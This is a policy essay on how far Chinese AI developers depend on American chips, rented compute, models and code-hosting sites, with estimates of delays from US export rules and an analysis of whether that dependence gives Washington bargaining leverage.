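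China also has interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, which apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including those from abroad. Providers of chatbots that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. No leading American chatbot has gone through this process for the mainland. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked.

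The measures exempt companies and research institutes that use generative AI without offering it to the public. An Alibaba engineer who uses Claude at work therefore doesn't break them, though the connection may break the rule on gateways. A relay that sells Claude to anyone with a WeChat account is more likely to break the measures, because it offers the public an unregistered service. 凤凰网 overlooks these Chinese rules when it says the usual workarounds are legal everywhere.

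Enforcement seems to have been selective. Tens of thousands of relays were running in 2026, and the Ministry of State Security's June warning was about data leaks. Beijing has reasons to tolerate some of the trade, since Chinese programmers and AI companies benefit from American models, but it could close many relays quickly.

### Shared code and models

Chinese developers also depend on GitHub and Hugging Face, two American websites that have no regional ban of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic impose. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, stores software projects and lets programmers around the world work on them together. Hugging Face does something similar for open-weight models and training data. An engineer training a model might download PyTorch, the most widely used training toolkit, from GitHub and an existing model's parameters from Hugging Face.

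Software falls outside the US Export Administration Regulations once its owner has published it, meaning that anyone can get it and is free to pass it on. Some encryption software is an exception. The exemption doesn't depend on who downloads the software, so even a blacklisted company such as Z.AI can lawfully use PyTorch.

Free software is not always exempt from US export rules. Nvidia lets anyone download CUDA, the software programmers use to run calculations on its chips, but its license limits redistribution, so the export rules probably still apply. Z.AI would seem to need a US export license for CUDA, though most other Chinese developers would not.

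The Bureau of Industry and Security could try to narrow the exemption, but it would face a constitutional challenge, because a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. Sanctions are another option, but Congress has largely excluded published information from the president's emergency economic powers. In the closest precedent, GitHub applied US sanctions to users in Iran, Syria and Crimea in 2019 by restricting their private projects and paid accounts, but it left public code available.

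A block would also be hard to enforce. Git, the system GitHub is built on, normally gives everyone who copies a project its full history, so people in China already have many complete copies of the important projects. Someone outside the block would need to download each update only once for others to share it inside China.

China's filters have blocked Hugging Face since 2023, which partly shows how an American block would affect Chinese developers. Developers in China use mirror sites, which copy Hugging Face's contents, or ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs. In the same period, Chinese companies became the leading publishers of open-weight models. The comparison is imperfect because the mirrors' operators can still reach Hugging Face and Chinese companies still publish their models there. An American block that also stopped the mirrors would do more harm, but it would have to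 stop every copy made in a third country.

GitHub would be harder to replace because programmers also use it to report bugs, discuss changes and review each other's work, and a mirror provides only the code. China blocked GitHub for a few days in January 2013 and restored access after programmers protested.

Americans would be harmed too. Many of them use Alibaba's Qwen models, and Chinese programmers fix faults in software that American companies run. If GitHub blocked those programmers, projects could split into Chinese and American versions, and security fixes made for one might reach the other late or not at all. Inside China, a block would mainly hurt students and small companies, because large companies such as Alibaba could download the same code through offices abroad, such as Alibaba's in Singapore.

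## How dependent Chinese developers are

A developer depends on a supplier to the extent that it would still be worse off after switching to the best substitutes. That loss can be much larger or smaller than the supplier's share of what the developer buys. Losing GitHub, for example, would do Alibaba little harm, because its engineers could get the same code another way. The same test applies to chips and American models.

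### Use, preference and dependence

A lab can use few American chips and still depend on them heavily if it can't replace them. A lab that did 90 percent of its work on Nvidia chips, but could switch within a month to Chinese chips of similar speed and price, would be set back only about a month by losing Nvidia. A lab that did 90 percent of its work on Chinese chips would use far fewer American chips, but it would depend on them far more if its engineers couldn't get the final training run of its largest model to work on anything but Nvidia machines.

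Chinese developers can prefer an American model without depending on it. A programmer in Shanghai who buys Claude through a relay at a tenth of the official price prefers it at that price, but might do nearly as well with Kimi or Qwen.

Low use of American chips can also be a misleading measure of dependence. Hundreds of thousands of licensed H200s were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not let them in. This is weak evidence of what DeepSeek or ByteDance could have done with the chips. An analyst quoted by Egypt Independent described the government as torn between needing advanced chips soon and wanting China to do without them.

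To measure dependence, one would need to know how much of a developer's compute comes from the supplier, how good and how expensive the substitutes are, and how long switching takes. If a developer gets a share r of its compute from one source and can replace a fraction f of that in time for its next model, its net loss is

s = r × (1 − f)

A lab that rents 60 percent of its compute abroad and can replace a third of that would lose 40 percent of its total compute if it were cut off. The large Chinese developers do not publish how much of their compute they rent abroad. The share they could replace depends on how much time they have, and may be close to zero after a month and close to 100 percent after several years.

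National figures are only a rough guide to how much computing power Chinese developers use. The research group Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. But ByteDance uses chips in Johor, Malaysia, that don't count toward China's share, and many chips in Virginia serve customers in Europe. Smuggling also makes the figures less reliable. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia.

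### Delays and shortages in 2026

The most specific evidence comes from two people who spoke anonymously to Reuters, in the article The Business Times carried in late November. They said Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation. That person said Z.AI had hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but that the new US rule on remote access could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

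The rule can't explain much of the delay so far, because it had been in force for only a week and existing data centers have until February to get a license. GLM-5.5 is also a big step for Z.AI, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and large models are often late for ordinary technical reasons. On 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times that size. If this is true, the delay hurt customers less than it might seem, though Z.AI has an obvious interest in making a stopgap look good.

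Moonshot's major releases are forecast to come twelve months or more apart, instead of six, if it loses all its overseas compute. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so K4 would then arrive in mid-2027 instead of around January. Cornelißen stresses that all these details come from insiders, and cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing K3.

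After the US announced the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to two people cited in The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the late-October price of $7.72 per chip per hour, that sum would rent about 2,200 B300s for a year, roughly eleven times what the rule allows without a license. This is better evidence that the rule matters to Moonshot than a forecast is, but the company may since have found chips elsewhere.

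*Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, July 2026) reported that Moonshot was planning a model much larger than Kimi K3 and looking for more Blackwell chips to train it.

DeepSeek's researchers reportedly calculated in October that their lag behind the best American models would grow to nine months, from three to six, if they could no longer distill those models at all. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), a short summary, gives no source for this estimate, so it is weak evidence at most.

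Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training timelines of Tencent's next models, Chan reports. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote enormous computing power to research on its next generation of models, while his own team used most of its computing power to serve customers.

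Moonshot ran into the same conflict in July. Within days of releasing K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand was "close to the limits of our current capacity" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the top American models. Export controls may not have been the only cause of the shortage, because a popular launch can overwhelm any company. OpenAI, which faced no export controls, paused sign-ups for its paid service in November 2023.

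### A simple model of lost compute

Suppose that producing a new model takes a fixed amount of computing work, W, including experiments, and that the developer can do C of it a month. The time between releases is then T = W / C. If the developer loses a share s of its compute, the time becomes

T′ = T / (1 − s)

The interval doubles when s is one half. Under this model, Moonshot's forecast implies that it expects to lose half its compute, even after finding whatever replacements it can. If a developer had the same share of its compute abroad as the Chinese industry as a whole, about a third by the end of 2027, losing that share would lengthen its interval from six months to nine. It makes sense that a start-up that rents most of its compute would be hit harder.

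The model leaves out improvements in methods, which keep reducing the computation developers need to get the same result. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a lab that loses half its chips can do as much as before once efficiency has doubled. That takes ln 2 / ln 6, or about 0.39 years, which is a little over four and a half months.

These gains also shorten the wait for the next model. If each month's improvements apply at once to all the remaining work, the new interval in years comes from

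6^T′ − 1 = (√6 − 1) / (1 − s)

| Share of compute lost | Interval, no efficiency gains | Interval, sixfold gains a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months |
| One quarter | 8 months | 7.2 months |
| One third | 9 months | 7.7 months |
| One half | 12 months | 9.1 months |
| Three quarters | 24 months | 12.8 months |

With the efficiency gains, a developer has to lose 71 percent of its compute for the interval to double. Moonshot's forecast is therefore consistent with losing 50 to 71 percent of its compute, depending on how much progress in methods its planners assumed.

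A Chinese lab that loses half its compute can return to its earlier level through about four and a half months of efficiency gains, but American companies also become more efficient in that time, and they keep all their chips. If both sides become six times as efficient each year, the lab stays about four and a half months further behind than if it had kept its compute.

A halt to growth in a Chinese lab's stock of chips is worse than a single cut, because the lab falls further behind every year. Suppose better methods multiply the effective compute of both an American and a Chinese lab by six a year. If the American lab's stock of chips also grows 2.5-fold a year, its effective compute grows 15-fold. If the Chinese lab's stock stays the same size, it falls about four months further behind each year.

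Real developers differ from the model in several ways. Chips do not speed up all of their work. If collecting data, testing and fixing mistakes take up half of the six-month interval, a developer would have to lose two thirds of its chips for the interval to double, because computing time would have to grow from three months to nine. A developer can also protect its training schedule by taking chips away from its customers, who then face slow service and closed subscriptions. Or it can release a smaller model on time, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.4.

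The model also treats all compute as interchangeable, but a lab that keeps 60 percent of its compute in small clusters around Asia may be unable to train its flagship AI model at all. Efficiency gains partly depend on compute, because researchers find them by running experiments. A lab with fewer chips will find fewer improvements of its own, though it can still read about those found elsewhere.

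### Chinese-made chips

Huawei, the telecom equipment maker, largely determines how much of the lost compute Chinese developers can replace. Its Ascend chips are the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. The figures below for two Ascend chips come from press reports and the plans Huawei announced in September 2025.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,800 | 3,200 |
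| Huawei Ascend 950DT, planned for late 2026 | about 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia GB300 | about 60,000 | 8,000 |

The 910C comes fairly close to an H200. The successor Huawei plans has faster memory but a lower total processing performance (TPP), which suggests that the company found it hard to make a more powerful chip in quantity. The GB300's TPP reflects its speed with 4-bit numbers. It is about three times as fast as a 910C with the 16-bit numbers common in training.

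Alibaba also designs chips. In September 2026 its chief executive called the new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China, according to Chan. Alibaba was describing its own product and comparing it only with other chips in China.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips and delivers about 300 petaflops, compared with 180 for an Nvidia rack of 72 chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the Huawei system used about four times as much electricity as the Nvidia rack. China can supply the electricity because it builds power plants quickly, but finding five times as many chips is harder.

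Two bottlenecks limit China's production of advanced AI chips. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes advanced chips without the best lithography machines, which the Dutch company ASML may not sell to China. As a result, SMIC produces fewer working chips at a higher cost. The other bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of it, and the United States restricted sales to China in December 2024.

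Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Each chip needs eight stacks of memory, so Huawei would need about 4.8 million stacks. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks that year, enough for about 250,000 chips. Huawei would have to get the rest from stockpiles it built up before the restrictions, or from the memory it said it was designing itself.

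In computing power, 250,000 of the 910C equal about 200,000 H100s, and 600,000 equal about 485,000. These figures rest on plans and forecasts from 2025, so actual output may have been quite different. Even the lower figure is at least double the 30,000 to 100,000 H200s imported to the mainland under license by November 2026. If output was in the forecast range, Chinese factories are already a bigger source of compute than legal imports.

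Replacing the 2,200 B300s that Moonshot might have rented in Indonesia would take about 6,900 of Huawei's 910C chips, if both chips ran equally close to their top speed. That is between 1 and 3 percent of a year's production in these estimates, so Huawei could supply one start-up without much trouble. But the rule affects every large Chinese developer at once, and they will all want the same chips.

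Chinese chipmakers also rely on foreign suppliers. Stewart reports that Epoch AI's research found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain. A developer that replaces Nvidia chips with Huawei's still depends indirectly on imported machinery and, for now, probably on stocks of imported memory.

Software also slows a switch away from Nvidia's chips. PyTorch runs on Huawei's chips with an add-on, so an ordinary program may need few changes. But leading developers write a lot of their own low-level code to get the most out of Nvidia's chips, and they have to rewrite it for each new kind of chip. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers in its office, and went back to Nvidia for training while using Ascend to run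 the model. Faults do less damage when running a finished model, because they interrupt a few answers rather than a training run on thousands of chips.

Other developers have shown that large-scale training on Chinese chips is possible. In May 2025 Huawei described training Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips, and said the model performed about as well as DeepSeek's R1. In January 2026 Z.AI released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained on Huawei chips from start to finish. However, these accounts come from the chips' maker and one of its partners, and they do not include what the training cost or how many runs failed.

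Lau expects Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips "over the longer run" and says the industry is progressing very fast. This is consistent with his complaint about the US rule, because a company can depend heavily on Nvidia for its next model and only slightly for one it trains in 2030.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

Estimates of the gap range from about two months to eight, depending on the test and the date.

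*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a broad index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

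The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's parameters on 4 November. It has since grown to 93 days because it increases daily until a better model comes out. Customers could already use K3.1 Pro in the second half of October, about seven weeks after Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By the same method, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release and Kimi K3 was 95.

| What the test covers | Date | Lag |
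|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, open-weight models on average (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 4 months |
| Length of task a model can complete (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, best open-weight model (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| US government assessment of DeepSeek's newest model | April 2026 | about 8 months |

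The September figures come from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the cybersecurity figure from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and the April assessment from Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). All but the Axios assessment compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only approximates a comparison of China with the United States. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed, and American laboratories may have better unreleased models.

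The gap also varies by task. Kimi K3 came first in a ranking for designing websites in July 2026. That month, British and American government testers gave it 32.2 percent for hacking ability, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). One of the tests measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

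Mozilla puts Claude Fable 5 ahead of K3 by 92 Elo points in professional work such as reports and analysis, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63 percent of the time.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set of tests for all years, because each benchmark suits only the models of its period. On an old test, both sides score nearly full marks and the gap seems to vanish. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, but a percentage doesn't show how long the gap takes to close. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro is 8 percent below the leader, which corresponds to a lag of about three months.

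### Why a small gap proves little about dependence

Fortune (2026) called Kimi K3 "a remarkable closing of the gap" that China achieved despite export controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for at least another six months. But Kimi K3's performance does not show that Chinese developers no longer need American technology, or that the controls have failed.

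Moonshot reportedly used American chips and models to close the gap with American developers. It relied on Nvidia chips abroad to develop K3, and K3.1 Pro benefited from distilling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the report that Reuters summarizes in *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026). The evidence on distillation is disputed, and researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) saw no evidence that K3 was built this way. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese models' abilities into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. A lag in months measures both parts together, and dependence is how much that lag would grow without the American part.

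A follower also has an easier job. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result sixfold each year, a developer that matches an American model three months late needs about 36 percent less compute than the original took, and one that is six months late needs 59 percent less. It also knows in advance that the result is possible, so it avoids some expensive failures. A developer can therefore be only slightly behind despite a large shortage of chips.

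But chip supply alone can't explain how far Chinese developers lag behind American ones. If it did, a country with a seventh of America's computing power would be about 13 months behind at that rate of improvement, and the measured gap is much smaller. Rented and smuggled chips, distillation, good engineering and a willingness to use fewer chips to serve customers could all help explain the difference, but the gap does not show how much each contributes.

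The controls should be judged against what Chinese developers would have built without them, which nobody can observe. With unlimited Nvidia chips, Moonshot might have matched Fable 5.1 on the day it came out, or it might have gained only a few weeks. Controls can also limit how many people a developer can serve without holding back its best model much, as when Moonshot turned new subscribers away. The rule on remote access came after K3.1 Pro, so scores from 2026 are little help in judging the rule's effect.

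Kimi K4 will be a better test. If it comes out around January 2027 and is again about two months behind, Moonshot either needed its overseas chips less than its insiders said or found replacements in time. If the same model comes out six months later, it will be about eight months behind at release.

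## The argument that dependence gives the United States leverage

If Chinese developers would lose months of progress without American chips and models, Washington might be able to win concessions from Beijing by threatening to cut off access. Leverage is the ability to change another party's conduct by granting, withholding or threatening to withhold something it depends on. Dependence alone does not provide leverage, because the supplier's government may lack the power to stop the sales, or the buyer may not believe that it would.

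### Trade as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out the basic theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Both countries gain from trade, so a government that can interrupt it can make its partner poorer, and the partner may make concessions to prevent that. Hirschman called this the influence effect. Its strength depends on how much the partner gains from the trade, and on how long and painful it would be for the partner to find other buyers and suppliers.

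His main example was Nazi Germany, which bought crops from Bulgaria and its neighbors in the 1930s, often at more than the world price. By 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but Bulgarian goods made up less than 2 percent of Germany's imports. Losing the trade would have hurt Bulgaria badly and Germany hardly at all. Germany had created this imbalance partly by offering generous terms.

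Hirschman also described a supply effect, in which a country uses trade to stockpile what it needs and shifts its purchases toward partners it trusts. In an essay on interest.co.nz, the economist Barry Eichengreen sees the same effect in today's stockpiling of rare earths and the drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. If a country takes these steps in time, its trading partners have less leverage over it.

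### Watching a hub and closing it

Hirschman wrote mostly about pairs of countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) extended the idea to networks. Its main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Each new member made the system more useful to the others, so rivals could hardly compete, and a decentralized business came to rely on one hub.

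A state with authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could observe every inmate. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. For example, SWIFT cut off Iranian banks in 2012 under European Union sanctions and reconnected most of them in 2016, after Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear program.

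The state needs both legal or physical control of the hub and institutions that can use that control. On the internet, US agencies collected vast amounts of data from American companies, but Washington had no comparable means of ordering those companies to shut other countries out. If several states share control, they may have to act together. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines the result as a "bargaining advantage", which makes it a means to some further end.

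American chips, cloud computing and models differ in how well they suit each use:

| Channel | Watching | Cutting off |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Poor once the chip has left the seller | Strong for the next shipment, useless for chips already in China |
| Compute rented abroad | The data center knows the customer and the load, but usually not the model | Strong since November 2026, through US authority over the chips |
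| Models used through an API | The AI company sees questions and answers, though a relay hides the user | Easy for the company, legally doubtful for the government |

Hosted models therefore resemble the internet in Farrell and Newman's account. Anthropic could count the requests it traced to Alibaba and read what DeepSeek's customers had typed, but when the Commerce Department restricted two Claude models in June 2026, lawyers questioned whether it had the authority to do so. By contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has broad power to stop chip sales but can see little of what happens to the chips afterward.

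Cutting off access can also weaken the ability to monitor Chinese developers. When Anthropic closes an account, it stops seeing what that customer does. A data center operator that drops its Chinese customers can no longer report how many chips they use. This loss of information is one argument for allowing limited sales. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes a "sliding scale" of permitted chips, based on performance, as a way to keep American companies present in China and preserve some "visibility" there.

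### Three strategies

American officials and executives often mean different things by "leverage" over China's AI industry. Some want to slow the industry down, others to keep it buying American products, and others to trade access for something.

Denying China advanced technology became official U.S. policy in 2022. In September of that year, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. BIS restricted advanced AI chips three weeks later. In testimony to a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025), who runs national security policy at Anthropic and worked on technology in Biden's White House, called access to chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the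 gap. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* argues that compute can be controlled because it is scarce and passes through supply chains that governments can restrict, while China has plenty of data, factories and skilled people.

In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling H200 chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The comparison is exaggerated, because an H200 has many ordinary uses. Anthropic also competes with the companies that would buy the chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects to the assumption behind the comparison. It says that American concern about anybody misusing AI narrowed to the concern that China might gain "unspecified advantages" by building human-level AI first.

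Advocates of continued supply want Chinese developers to keep using American technology, though not the best of it. When the United States let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He said the idea was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that the sales would stop Huawei from taking the whole Chinese market and using the income to compete abroad. Two months earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had called the export controls a failure, saying his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent.

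The argument depends on the cost of rewriting software for Huawei's chips, which grows with every program written for Nvidia's. Selling Chinese developers attractive chips therefore makes them more dependent over time, much as Germany made Bulgaria dependent by paying high prices for its exports. Huang and Amodei took opposite sides on China throughout 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. Huang has an obvious commercial interest in the outcome.

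The argument is weak where it depends on Huawei's supply. If Huawei can sell every AI chip it makes, an H20 sold to Alibaba takes no sale from Huawei and only adds to China's total compute. Advocates can answer that engineers' time is also scarce, and that a team with enough Nvidia chips will not spend a year fixing Huawei's software. That reply is reasonable while Chinese factories produce too few chips, but the extra chips are useful immediately and the effect on software takes longer.

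Bargaining means offering access, or threatening to end it, to win a concession. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" in July 2025. The most explicit proposal about AI itself is in Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), which argues that China will not accept a deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests starting smaller, with a shared way to define urgent safety concerns and an exchange of research.

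| | Denial | Continued supply | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Washington does | Blocks chips and compute | Sells chips below the best | Makes access depend on a demand |
| What it needs from China | Nothing | Further purchases | A concession |
| What happens to dependence | Falls as China finds substitutes | Lasts or grows | Must last until China has kept its side |
| What failure looks like | China keeps up anyway | China uses the chips and still switches to its own | China refuses, or gets access for nothing |

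When the United States denies access, it uses power but not leverage as defined above, because it limits what Chinese developers can do without asking anyone in China to behave differently.

### A lead as time for safety

Some advocates of denial also argue that a longer American lead would let American companies slow down. Amodei made this argument in early 2025 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology. He agreed with critics of AI legislation that China would jump ahead if the United States simply slowed itself down. But he said export controls could create a margin, and that with a two-year lead, American companies might spend six months of it making their systems safe. He added that the plan "may be futile".

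The lead in late 2026 was much shorter than two years. On 3 December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best public closed models by Raschka's measure, and a quarter of that gap is about 23 days. Parekh notes that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the "speed limit" Amodei wants on AI systems building their successors. A 14-day pause fits within the lead, but the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain for safety research in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is far longer than the lead.

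However, the American lead may be better measured in compute than in time. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute. As AI systems take over more research, extra compute increasingly works like extra researchers, who can run more experiments at once. On this view, the United States could slow down for a while and still move faster later.

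Parrack lists several ways the argument could fail. For example, export controls could break down, or China could pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. Pooling would matter a great deal, because if five American companies shared the nine units equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a fully pooled China. But Beijing would have to take chips from companies that need them to serve customers, and it has not managed to get its developers to use one kind of chip, let alone share one cluster.

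Bargaining with chips is also harder if the American lead in compute is what allows the United States to slow down, because selling China chips in return for an agreement to slow down would use up that lead. Amodei's own plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), avoids this exchange by having Washington seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

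### When a threat should work

A threat gives Beijing a reason to concede only if conceding makes a difference. Let p be the chance that Washington cuts off access if Beijing refuses a demand, and q the chance that it does so even if Beijing agrees. L is Beijing's loss from a cutoff and C is the cost of the concession. Beijing does better by agreeing when

(p − q) × L > C

Suppose a cutoff would delay China's next models by six months, and the concession Washington wants would be as bad for Beijing as a two-month delay. If Beijing expects a 90 percent chance of a cutoff if it refuses and a 20 percent chance if it agrees, agreeing saves it an average of 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 months, so it should agree. If it thinks Washington would probably cut it off anyway, and puts the chance after agreeing at 70 percent, agreeing saves only 1.2 months and it should refuse. The risk from refusing is the same in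 both cases. Thomas Schelling made the same point about military threats in *Arms and Influence* (1966), where he argued that a threat has to come with an assurance that complying will prevent the punishment.

Amodei's proposal keeps the controls in place whatever China does, so q is nearly 100 percent and the controls give Beijing no reason to sign a safety agreement. Beijing would have to want an agreement for its own sake, which is possible because a company or country that is behind gains from a rule that slows everyone. Chinese commentators quickly noticed the problem. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, complained that Amodei calls for restrictions to slow China down while saying that pacing AI will eventually require cooperation with China. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof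 that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The ministry would probably object to any American restriction, so its statement is weak evidence of what it would accept in private.

Small agreements may not need leverage. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes the steps the White House took, alongside a Chinese state visit in September 2026, toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline requires each side to give up very little, whereas a limit on training would require each government to give up far more and to let the other verify its compliance.

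### What the argument assumes

The full case for leverage rests on five premises:

1. China depends on American chips, compute or models more than it can quickly replace.
2. Washington controls the channel.
3. American companies and allied governments comply.
4. The loss affects something that matters to Beijing.
5. Washington would carry out its threat, and would lift it if Beijing gave way.

Denial can succeed without the last two, because it asks nothing of Beijing.

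The reported delays at Moonshot and Z.AI, and the warning from Tencent's president, are the best support for the claim that China cannot quickly replace what it would lose. Critics reply that controls push China to build substitutes, so each year of pressure leaves the United States with less it can threaten to withhold. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra responds by asking where China would be if it had the chips as well as the talent and energy. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, suggests that SMIC would by now be ahead of Intel.

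China wanted to make its own chips before the controls, and set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014. But the controls increased demand for Chinese chips. Alibaba had little reason to buy a weaker Chinese chip while it could buy Nvidia's best. The premise that Chinese developers depend on American technology therefore holds for the next model or two, but weakens with time. The United States would have much less leverage in a bargain that took five years to negotiate than in one struck in 2027.

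Washington has the most control over the supply of new chips in large numbers. The foreign direct product rule covers chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Chip factories and packaging firms must presume that an advanced chip falls under the AI controls unless they can show otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule removed some of the ways to show this when the chip's designer is in a country to which AI chip exports require a license. The change makes it harder for a Chinese company to have chips made through a design firm in a country such as Singapore.

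Smuggling may weaken American leverage without eliminating it. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, said recent cases suggested that "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China. He said this could undermine years of policy and concluded that Washington needed stronger rules and enforcement. A few thousand smuggled chips can rescue a start-up, but a developer planning a cluster of 50,000 cannot count on smugglers to supply it. Washington has much less control over models than over chips. It could not promise Beijing access to Claude, because Anthropic's own ban would remain.

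Companies have mostly complied, and since November some chip sellers have refused business that the law still allows. But Nvidia spent years designing chips to fall just under the limits, so its cooperation depends on how much a rule costs it and how much political trouble it is in. The United States also puts direct pressure on other governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and that possible penalties include import restrictions, new license requirements and a less favorable status under US export rules.

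Such pressure may make Malaysia comply but still weaken the American position. Farrell and Newman argue that allies are the countries most able to build alternatives to American hubs, and could do so if Washington abused its power. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports experts' concern that Washington decides "on the fly" who may use advanced models, just as cheap Chinese ones become good enough for many buyers. Allies can switch models fairly easily but have no comparable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC, so the argument that dependence gives the United States leverage is stronger for chips than for models.

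It is harder to judge whether a cutoff would hurt the Chinese government than whether it would hurt a developer such as Moonshot. Developers would bear the loss first, but only the government can make the concessions Washington might want, such as limits on military AI or on training. The government has kept hundreds of thousands of American H20 and H200 chips out of the country, which suggests that it will accept slower models for a time in order to build up Chinese chipmakers. A threat to stop sending those chips therefore gives Washington little leverage.

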